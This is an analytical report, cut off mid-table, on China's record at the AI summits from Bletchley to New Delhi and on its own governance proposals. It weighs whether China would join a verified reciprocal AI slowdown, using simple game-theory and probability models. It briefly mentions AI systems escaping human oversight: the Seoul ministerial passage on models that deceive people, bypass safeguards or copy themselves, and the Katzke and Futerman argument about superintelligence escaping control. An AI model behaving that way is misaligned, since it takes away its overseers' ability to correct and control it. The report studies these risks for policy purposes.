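# China's positions on mutual AI restraint and red lines in international forums

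## What mutual restraint means and who speaks for China

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means that two or more rivals each limit what they build or use, on condition that the others do the same. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since November 2023, China has signed summit declarations on AI risk and agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear launch decisions. Some of its leading scientists have endorsed limits that AI systems should never cross. Over the same period, Beijing has pushed China's AI industry to catch up with America's. If the United States and its allies slowed AI development and proposed that China do the same, under checks that each side could apply to the other, does China's public record suggest that it would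 agree?

### Five steps of growing cost

Much of the disagreement over that question comes from treating very different commitments as one. These commitments fall into five steps, each requiring more of a government than the last.

1. Acknowledging a risk. A government states, alone or in a joint declaration, that advanced AI could do serious harm. This costs it almost nothing.
2. Promising to talk. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Talks take up officials' time and leave development untouched.
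3. Banning one use. A government agrees never to let AI do a particular job, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Its laboratories can go on building whatever they like.
4. Banning a capability. Nobody may build a system that can do a certain thing, for instance copy itself to other computers without human approval. Developers might have to abandon systems that they could otherwise have sold.
5. Slowing development. A government deliberately reduces the pace at which its most capable systems advance, and gives up some growth, some military potential and perhaps its place relative to its rival.

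A limit on a use or a capability is a red line if no one is ever to cross it.

A government can agree to one step without agreeing to the next. In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he added in the same interview that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A ban on one use can be easy to accept because it doesn't limit the wider competition, and Chinese officials can reason this way too.

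China regulates its own AI companies whatever the United States does. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, makes developers register AI models and test them before release, mainly to keep political control over online content. These rules are good evidence that Beijing will constrain its industry for its own reasons, but weak evidence that it would accept constraints as part of a bargain. Sheehan, a researcher who favours dialogue, expects the important safety measures to be domestic for now. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, he says an exchange of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too" is unlikely. If he is right, China could do a good deal about AI safety without ever joining a reciprocal slowdown.

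### Conditional willingness

Conditional willingness is readiness to accept a limit if, and only if, the rival accepts it too and can be seen to keep it. A small game makes the idea exact. Two players choose at the same moment whether to restrain their AI development or to race, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Each player's payoff (higher is better) depends on both choices:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
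|---|---|---|
| Player restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Player races | 3 | 2 |

If one player thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, the first player's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A player who puts the chance at 60% will race, expecting 2.6 rather than 2.4, even though it prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. At 70%, the same player will restrain, expecting 2.8 rather than 2.7.

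If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 2 for racing and 4*p* for holding back. Holding back would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This player therefore races even when it is certain that the other will hold back. Game theorists call the original game a trust dilemma and the altered one a prisoner's dilemma.

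Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, works by raising *p*. An inspection scheme that raises the trust-dilemma player's confidence from 60% to 70% changes its decision. The prisoner's-dilemma player learns only that its rival has left itself exposed, so in a single round verification gives it no reason to hold back. If the players meet repeatedly and each can catch the other cheating, the fear of losing future cooperation may keep even the prisoner's-dilemma player honest. This is less likely if one player could win the contest permanently with a single successful sprint.

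There is disagreement over which of the two games describes the AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished, and a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would endanger its own maker if it escaped control. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people running it extreme power at home. Racing alone is therefore worth much less than it looks. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that their text requires, are 10 for joint cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for joint defection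 and 0 for cooperating alone. The critical probability is then only 1/9, which fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. But this low threshold depends on the high payoff for joint cooperation, and if that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 1/2.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. A side that pauses alone loses security immediately, while the harm from unsafe AI comes later, so both sides cut safety work to the minimum. The security formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both countries, which explains much of the difference between this model and Katzke and Futerman's account.

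*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how states' choices to race or pause depend on how much shared harm they expect from an uncontrolled superintelligence. It sets the value of winning safely at 1, allows the harm to exceed that, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause when they judge the harm great enough, and both race when they judge it small, especially if they are nearly level. Between these cases, each would pause if it trusted the other. The model also has an outcome in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. This outcome is relevant here because American officials tend to cast China as the laggard. Bessent, for example, described its chip industry as "probably many years behind". The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the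 Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Nobody outside Beijing can directly observe whether China wants mutual restraint or would benefit more if only its rival held back. Public statements are limited evidence, because a government in either position has reason to praise joint restraint. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors or giving up something of value before the rival does, are better evidence.

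China's calculation also starts from US export controls, a limit it never agreed to. These rules restrict its access to advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and hence to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. In November 2026, according to Bessent, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing could see a slowdown that left these controls in place as a way to make the American lead permanent, so relief from them is an obvious condition for China to attach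 to one.

### Who speaks for China

Many people speak for China officially, but few of them could commit the state to anything. Sheehan gives the most detailed recent account of who holds authority, though he warns that parts of it are informed speculation. He writes that real political power lies with the Communist Party, which directs government bodies through reporting lines or through party committees inside them. Xi Jinping's own words therefore carry the most weight, particularly in a readout, which is a government's published account of a meeting and may differ from the other side's. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, ranks next. It issues the major development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. An AI slowdown could conflict with plans issued at that level, so a single ministry probably could not promise one.

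Three ministries do much of China's talking on AI abroad. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates. The ministry also headed the Chinese delegation to the US–China AI talks of 2024, which included the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the party's foreign affairs commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on where the science is heading, and China sent one of its vice-ministers to the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. The Commerce Ministry deals with export controls and threatens retaliation over chips. In September 2026 its spokesperson also announced a first dialogue on AI under the US–China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This overlap suggests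 that Beijing handles at least some AI diplomacy as a trade matter.

Two agencies that are less known abroad hold much of the practical authority over AI within China. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the country's binding AI rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT's release, although the government never announced that role. According to Sheehan, the officials and experts best placed to engage with Americans often have little power, and those with power often lack the experience or inclination to engage. A warm reception at a conference is therefore weak evidence of what the planning agency would accept.

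A report by the state news agency Xinhua of what Xi told a foreign leader serves as an official account. A commentary in a state newspaper may show which arguments the authorities welcome, but it does not commit the government to anything. Think tanks have more influence than their formal status suggests, because they help write policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, is under the industry ministry and does technical work behind its rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) described several think tanks and scholars contributing to the ministries' rulemaking. Their publications may preview policy or present only one side of an internal argument.

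Scientists are the furthest from state authority, though some are closer to it than others. In April 2026 sixteen scientific and technological associations jointly called for a global framework for AI governance, and the China Association for Science and Technology publicised the text, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*. This joint call is closer to an official position than a letter a professor signs in a personal capacity. Advocates' collections of Chinese statements can obscure such differences in authority. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, cites an expert's warning in a newspaper alongside a declaration signed by governments.

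### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is the hardest of these speakers to classify. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and test frontier systems. China created it partly for diplomatic reasons. In 2024 Washington was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and by Sheehan's account outside contacts told China that it could not be considered for an invitation without its own institute. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations.

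Eight institutions founded CnAISDA, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and two think tanks that work on information technology and industry. In the fullest study of the body, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) single out three people: Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. All three had government and foreign connections before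 CnAISDA existed.

CnAISDA has a narrow mandate. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government, and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models independently, as the British and American institutes were. By July 2026 its activities included more technical content. At a workshop it organised in Shanghai, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety evaluation and named loss of control among the main risks of frontier AI. But the work presented there came from member institutions, which fits Sheehan's doubt that the association has any power beyond theirs. Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the planning agency, though it is not formally part of the government.

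Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's leading figures are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and they read a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. They also think the government backed it chiefly to gain a place in global discussions, with economic growth as the more immediate priority. CnAISDA's support for a limit would therefore be evidence of what well-connected experts want, and it might show what officials are willing to hear, but it could not commit a Chinese laboratory to slowing down.

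### Four questions for every commitment

Because there are so many possible speakers and the steps differ so much, each case requires asking four questions: who committed, to which step, on what condition, and with what check? Bessent, for example, attributed the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 to both presidents. According to Xinhua's account, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader phrase that doesn't mention military decisions. In Bessent's version, the commitment is to the third step, a ban on one use, on the condition that both sides observe it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no public text against which to check either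 side's conduct.

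## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held international summits on AI at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each produced one or more joint texts that governments could choose to sign. The texts are not treaties, and no court or inspector enforces them. They are still a natural place to start looking for Chinese restraint, because China and the United States each had to decide whether to accept the same language on dangerous AI.

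### Bletchley, November 2023

According to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), former British prime minister Liz Truss criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. The timing was also awkward for Beijing, because the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, two weeks before the summit. At the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary.

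China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might act in ways its makers did not want. They added that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, and that they worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation.

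China acknowledged, in the same document as its main rival, that an AI system could do catastrophic damage without anyone intending it. But the wording is guarded. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", the phrase British ministers used a week later to describe the summit to Parliament.

The signatories promised much less than these risks might suggest. The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve", which appears four times. The governments resolved to work together, to intensify their cooperation, to support an international network of safety research, and to keep up a global dialogue. Their agenda had two parts. They would identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and each country would write its own risk-based policies, which would include more transparency from developers, ways of measuring what models can do, safety testing tools, and more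 expertise inside government. They noted that these policies could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a signatory could meet the commitment with whatever rules it already preferred.

The document used firmer language about developers than about states. The governments wrote that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged, but did not require, those companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the short document, including in the one passage where governments considered acting on frontier risks, which commits them to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

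The declaration sets no threshold of danger, no list of prohibited systems and no limit on the speed of development. Of the five steps described earlier, the signatories took the two least demanding, acknowledging a risk and promising to talk. They also agreed that regulation should be "pro-innovation" and that poorer countries should get help building their own AI capacity. A government that wanted to accelerate could quote the declaration in support. A commentary in China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, came close to doing this when it quoted the passage about using AI's opportunities "for good and for all" and said it shared the spirit of China's principle that every country has the right to develop and use AI.

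### Wu Zhaohui's speech and the second day

The sentence that people most often take as a sign of Chinese caution comes from Wu's speech: "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Reuters, carried by RTHK as *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit*, 2023). He also called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. Both statements are consistent with the declaration, and the second also matches what China's regulators were already doing at home.

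Wu gave at least as much attention to access to AI. Coulter, Sandle and James, also for Reuters, reported him as saying that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and that governments should cooperate to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available on open-source terms. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall that Wu was alluding to the American chip restrictions when he spoke of every nation's right to AI. Drexel added that China benefits from the open release of models, at a time when some in the West were moving away from it for fear of misuse.

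A slowdown agreement that limited China and the United States alike would be consistent with the equal-rights principle, but one that left the chip controls in place would be much harder to reconcile with it. Chinese negotiators could cite the principle, which is already on record, as grounds for refusing such a deal. Open source raises a more practical difficulty, because anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published it. If governments later agreed to ban a capability, they could not withdraw a published model that had it.

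Chinese state media gave readers abroad two different pictures of the summit. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* concentrated on the delegation's requests: more say for developing countries, equal weight for development and security, and attention to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October. The article mentions neither the declaration nor catastrophic harm, perhaps because Xinhua filed it on the opening day. A day later, Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) went further than the declaration by reporting that the signatories saw AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. Beijing's press was evidently free to repeat the alarming language. But in the same article, Li Zonghui, a Chinese specialist in AI law, praised China for allowing commercial use first and regulating when needed,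 which he said left more room for innovation than the European approach. This policy differs greatly from holding back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe.

China's role on the second day is less clear. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, said on the opening day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions held by "like-minded countries". Global Times quoted him with irritation, alongside earlier reports that Britain had considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions. Yet Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, wrote that Wu attended the government leaders' closed-door meetings on the second day, and that nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray is a researcher at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.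 The two accounts can both be true, since Dowden spoke only of some sessions. Hall and Ray did not report anything Wu said there, so his presence shows that Britain wanted China present for at least part of the sensitive discussion, but it reveals little about what China would have accepted.

The summit also produced a plan for testing frontier models before and after release, but it is not clear that China committed to it. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a government statement that participating countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation of models, while participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next ones. The statement does not name those countries. Six months later, when the United States, nine of its allies and partners, and the European Union cited the Bletchley leaders' session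 on safety testing as the basis for further work, China was not among them.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. China signed none of the three government texts it produced, all of which are reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Leaders from ten countries and the European Union agreed two of the texts on 21 May, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China's absence is unsurprising, since the leaders endorsed a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies, and called for AI that would "protect and promote democratic values". They also wanted to build a network of AI safety institutes among "key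 partners", when China had no such institute.

The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, is more revealing. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed it on 22 May, and the signatories were no longer only American allies, since they included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The statement is also the most specific of the early summit texts about dangerous capabilities. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or prone to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

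From there the ministers planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of risky models developed in their own countries. A ban on a capability would need an agreed threshold, among other things, but the ministers did not say what should happen once a model crossed one. Their commitment to manage risks also covered only models that were "commercially or publicly available", which would leave out a secret government project.

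China took part in these discussions but did not sign, as The Independent reported. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese representatives from government, universities, civil society and leading companies attended in person and joined the ministers' talks on AI safety. Neither account gives a reason for China's decision. Beijing may have objected to outside evaluation of Chinese models, or to shared thresholds that might later become obligations. It may equally have objected to the venue, because the ministers planned to work through a network of safety institutes that China had no part in designing. These explanations lead to different conclusions about a slowdown, and the decision not to sign doesn't show which is correct. It still matters that China did not sign the one text in which governments began to define dangerous capabilities,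 and that the United States did.

Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, went further than the Chinese government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Sixteen AI developers signed, and Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, described the aim as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Signatories also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

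On paper, Zhipu AI accepted a condition under which it would stop development. This was the most demanding promise any Chinese signatory made at these early summits, but it is weak evidence about China's position. Companies signed voluntarily and chose their own thresholds, so one could comply by setting its threshold very high, and no outside body was assigned to check. Zhipu AI's signature also didn't bind the Chinese state or the country's many other developers. The brokerage CLSA estimated that at least 130 large language models had been launched in China, a figure reported by Reuters and repeated by Global Times in 2023.

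### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit, and safety was no longer its main subject. The closing statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China is among them, but the United States and Britain are not. The Paris text is weaker than the Bletchley Declaration on nearly everything related to extreme risk.

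| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Nothing |
| Human control | "Issues of control" listed among the main risks | Nothing beyond a wish for "human-centric" AI |
| Frontier developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | A note of the voluntary commitments launched at earlier summits |
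| National policy | Each country to build risk-based policies | A call for "global reflection" on safety, development, rights and other matters |
| Research | A network for frontier AI safety research | Observatories on jobs and energy; support for a UN scientific panel |
| Development | Regulation should be "pro-innovation" | Innovation should "thrive"; a focus on open models; help for developing countries |
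| Limits on what anyone may build | None | None |

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, in a sentence about the integrity of information. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the Paris summit. According to a note at the top of the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement, like those of previous summits, covers only civil uses of AI. Even a strict limit in one of these texts would therefore not have applied to military systems.

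The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report, called China's signature a surprise, given the country's human rights record and the statement's language on rights. But China gave up nothing by signing and got international backing for several of its positions. In 2023 Wu had asked for open-source AI, and Chinese delegates had asked for a larger role for developing countries. The Paris signatories endorsed open models, promised to help developing countries build AI capacity, and backed a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations, where those countries have more of a voice.

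Beijing sent a much more senior figure to Paris than it had to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, who attended as Xi Jinping's special representative, is a vice premier and a member of the Political Bureau, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, written before the meeting, identified him as the highest-ranking Chinese official due to attend. According to the State Council of China (2025), Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that he also said Beijing wanted to help set global rules, while Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to the technology. His rank suggests that the leadership valued the occasion, but it is not evidence of growing concern about catastrophe,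 since the Paris summit's text had dropped the subject.

China did address frontier safety in Paris, through the launch of CnAISDA, which foreign specialists could now talk to about loss of control. The statement the Chinese government signed did not mention loss of control.

### Why Washington and London refused

China signed and the United States refused, but the reasons for the refusals don't support the conclusion that China was more willing to accept restraint.

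Washington never gave a formal reason for not signing the summit's statement. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain itself, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers, wrote that it had declined to do so. The best available guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In the extract in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to DW, he also warned about cheap AI from authoritarian states, saying that working with such partners meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". It seems likely that the administration disliked the summit's general enthusiasm for rules, and perhaps also signing alongside certain other countries. The statement set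 no limits that American companies would have had to obey, and Vance cited none in his speech.

Britain had the opposite objection. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about the "harder questions" of national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the prime minister's office denied it was following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. If ministers meant what they said, Britain refused because the statement was too weak on security, and its refusal would be poor evidence that it was reluctant to accept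 limits.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, a year later. News agencies reported at the time that China and the United States both endorsed the closing declaration, and that its initiatives were voluntary. If those reports are right, the two countries backed the same summit text, as they had at Bletchley, and again neither accepted a limit on developing AI.

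### From signature to willingness

How much should a signature change anyone's view of what China would do? That depends on how likely China was to sign anyway. Suppose an observer starts by putting the chance that China would join a reciprocal slowdown at 30%. Suppose also that a willing China would sign a text like Bletchley's with probability 95%, and an unwilling one with probability 90%, since signing costs so little. Once China has signed, the observer's estimate should become

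(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915, or about 31%.

If a text obliged every signatory to admit inspectors to its data centres, and a willing China would sign it with probability 60% and an unwilling one with probability 10%, a signature would raise the estimated probability that China is willing from 30% to 72%. All these figures are invented. A reader who thinks that Beijing finds it painful to admit catastrophic risk could put the chance of an unwilling China signing at Bletchley well below 90%, but even at 60%, a signature there would raise the estimate only to about 40%.

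Others saw more in the Bletchley declaration, partly because of what it suggested about relations between governments. Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that it was the first international agreement both China and the United States had signed since 2018. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told Sim that the joint signature was "very significant", because the two largest technology powers had put aside their differences in the global interest. He thought AI regulation was an easy subject for Xi and President Biden to take up next. Hall and Ray took the declaration as a sign that very different governments were worried about AI and knew that none could deal with it alone.

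The 2018 agreement on unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean is a useful comparison, though an unfavorable one for Bletchley. The parties undertook to keep their commercial fleets out of the area for years while scientists studied it. China accepted this reciprocal, precautionary ban alongside the United States, which shows that Beijing doesn't object in principle to such arrangements. But the parties gave up very little, since ice had kept commercial fleets away until then. A slowdown in AI would require both countries to restrain an industry they regard as vital.

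Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offered Henshall a more ambitious precedent, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms, yet they cooperated on the treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Rivals can therefore make agreements on a shared danger without first repairing their relations, so US–Chinese hostility does not rule out every deal. The treaty is a weaker precedent for an AI slowdown, because it mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the two superpowers went on building their own. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous models away from everyone else. China would find that awkward after saying at Bletchley that all countries have an equal right to AI and that developers should share it openly.

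Drexel was the most sceptical of the analysts whom Henshall interviewed. He said that anyone who thought the summit had brought the two countries together on AI was missing "the forest for the trees", because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China over chips. He also said American diplomats felt that China habitually put its contest with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change and space debris. Chinese commentators had the reverse complaint. Qin An, a security specialist quoted by Global Times, accused Western governments of forming a "small circle" against China while calling for global cooperation. Whether or not they are fair, both complaints bear on the trust that a reciprocal deal would need.

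Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was using advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in international agreements that it signs. This is a reason to discount the passages on human rights in the Paris statement. It is weaker evidence on whether China would break a precise limit that others could check, because each government decides for itself what counts as keeping a promise to respect broad values.

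Drexel also suggested that China might cooperate if its leaders came to believe that export controls had made it impossible to keep up with the United States. They might then push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. This makes sense in the trust dilemma described earlier, because a player that expects to lose the race gains less from racing against an active rival. If that payoff drops from 2 to 1, the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. China's willingness to slow down would then have little to do with safety, but a deal could still work if both sides could check compliance.

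By the time of the Paris summit, Chinese leaders had less reason to think this way. In 2023 Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Ernie Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, even in Chinese. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a free reasoning model, and Nvidia's share price fell by 17%, DW reported. If Drexel was right about the incentive, a China that felt it was catching up would have become less interested in strict rules during the same period that the summit texts became weaker.

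The pattern of signatures also suggests that they were not conditional promises. China signed with the United States at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul when the United States did, and signed in Paris when the United States refused. The Paris text set no limits, so China could sign without waiting for the United States. If it had set limits, a government that accepted them only when its rival did would have had no reason to sign.

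## China's own proposals for global AI governance

At summits hosted by other governments, China had to negotiate over the texts. Its own proposals are a better guide to what it wants, because its officials chose the subjects and wording. Since October 2023, China has issued a statement of principles, put a resolution to the UN General Assembly, published a thirteen-point plan and founded an international organisation in Shanghai.

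### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded it to the Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Because Xi announced the Initiative himself, it has more authority than the speech Wu Zhaohui gave at Bletchley two weeks afterwards.

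Wu took much of that speech from the Initiative. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains his points about equal rights, open-source technology and testing by level of risk. It also contains his sentence about human control, but as a duty of "R&D entities" (the companies and laboratories that build AI), where Wu said "we".

Taken literally, that duty would forbid anyone from building a system that people could not reliably control. That would make it a ban on a capability, the fourth of the five steps described earlier, and the most demanding measure China has proposed in its own name. But the duty appears in a list of good engineering practices, alongside better data and more explainable systems, with no account of how a developer would show that a system was under control, who would check, or whether work would have to stop if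 the system failed the check.

Two other passages in the Initiative come close to setting a limit. China asked all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and use of military AI. This is the only passage in the Initiative that recommends caution about developing a technology as well as using it, but a government could call almost any weapons programme prudent. China also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. Rules against these activities would be bans on particular uses, the third step, and would leave developers free to build more capable systems.

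The Initiative is much more definite about what other countries must not do to China. It states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and the disruption of the AI supply chain by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its chip rules the day before Xi's speech. The passage was almost certainly drafted earlier, but its drafters already had a target in the broad controls on advanced chips that Washington first imposed in 2022.

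In the Initiative, China supported discussions within the United Nations about setting up "an international institution to govern AI". This wording is stronger than anything in the summit declarations, since an institution that governs might have the power to set and enforce rules. However, the Initiative doesn't specify any powers for the institution. It says countries should make decisions gradually, by consensus, and with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". An institution run on those terms could not impose a limit on China or the United States without that country's agreement.

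### Capacity-building, brakes and the Action Plan

In July 2024, China put a resolution to the General Assembly on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to develop and use AI. Such resolutions are recommendations, but the choice of subject is still informative. China used a forum in which every UN member has a vote to ask for AI to reach more countries, rather than for limits on the most advanced systems.

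In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes. He more likely meant that safety lets AI development go faster, as reliable brakes let a driver do, than that development should slow down. This reading fits the "equal emphasis on development and security" that China had asked for in 2023 and the plan it published six months after Davos, in which safety work accompanies faster building. Even on this reading, somebody must be prepared to press the brakes in an emergency, and China's texts include little about when that would be.

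China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text. The table compares the plan's wording with the Initiative's.

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers to ensure AI "always remains under human control" | No mention of human control; "safety and controllability" among the aims |
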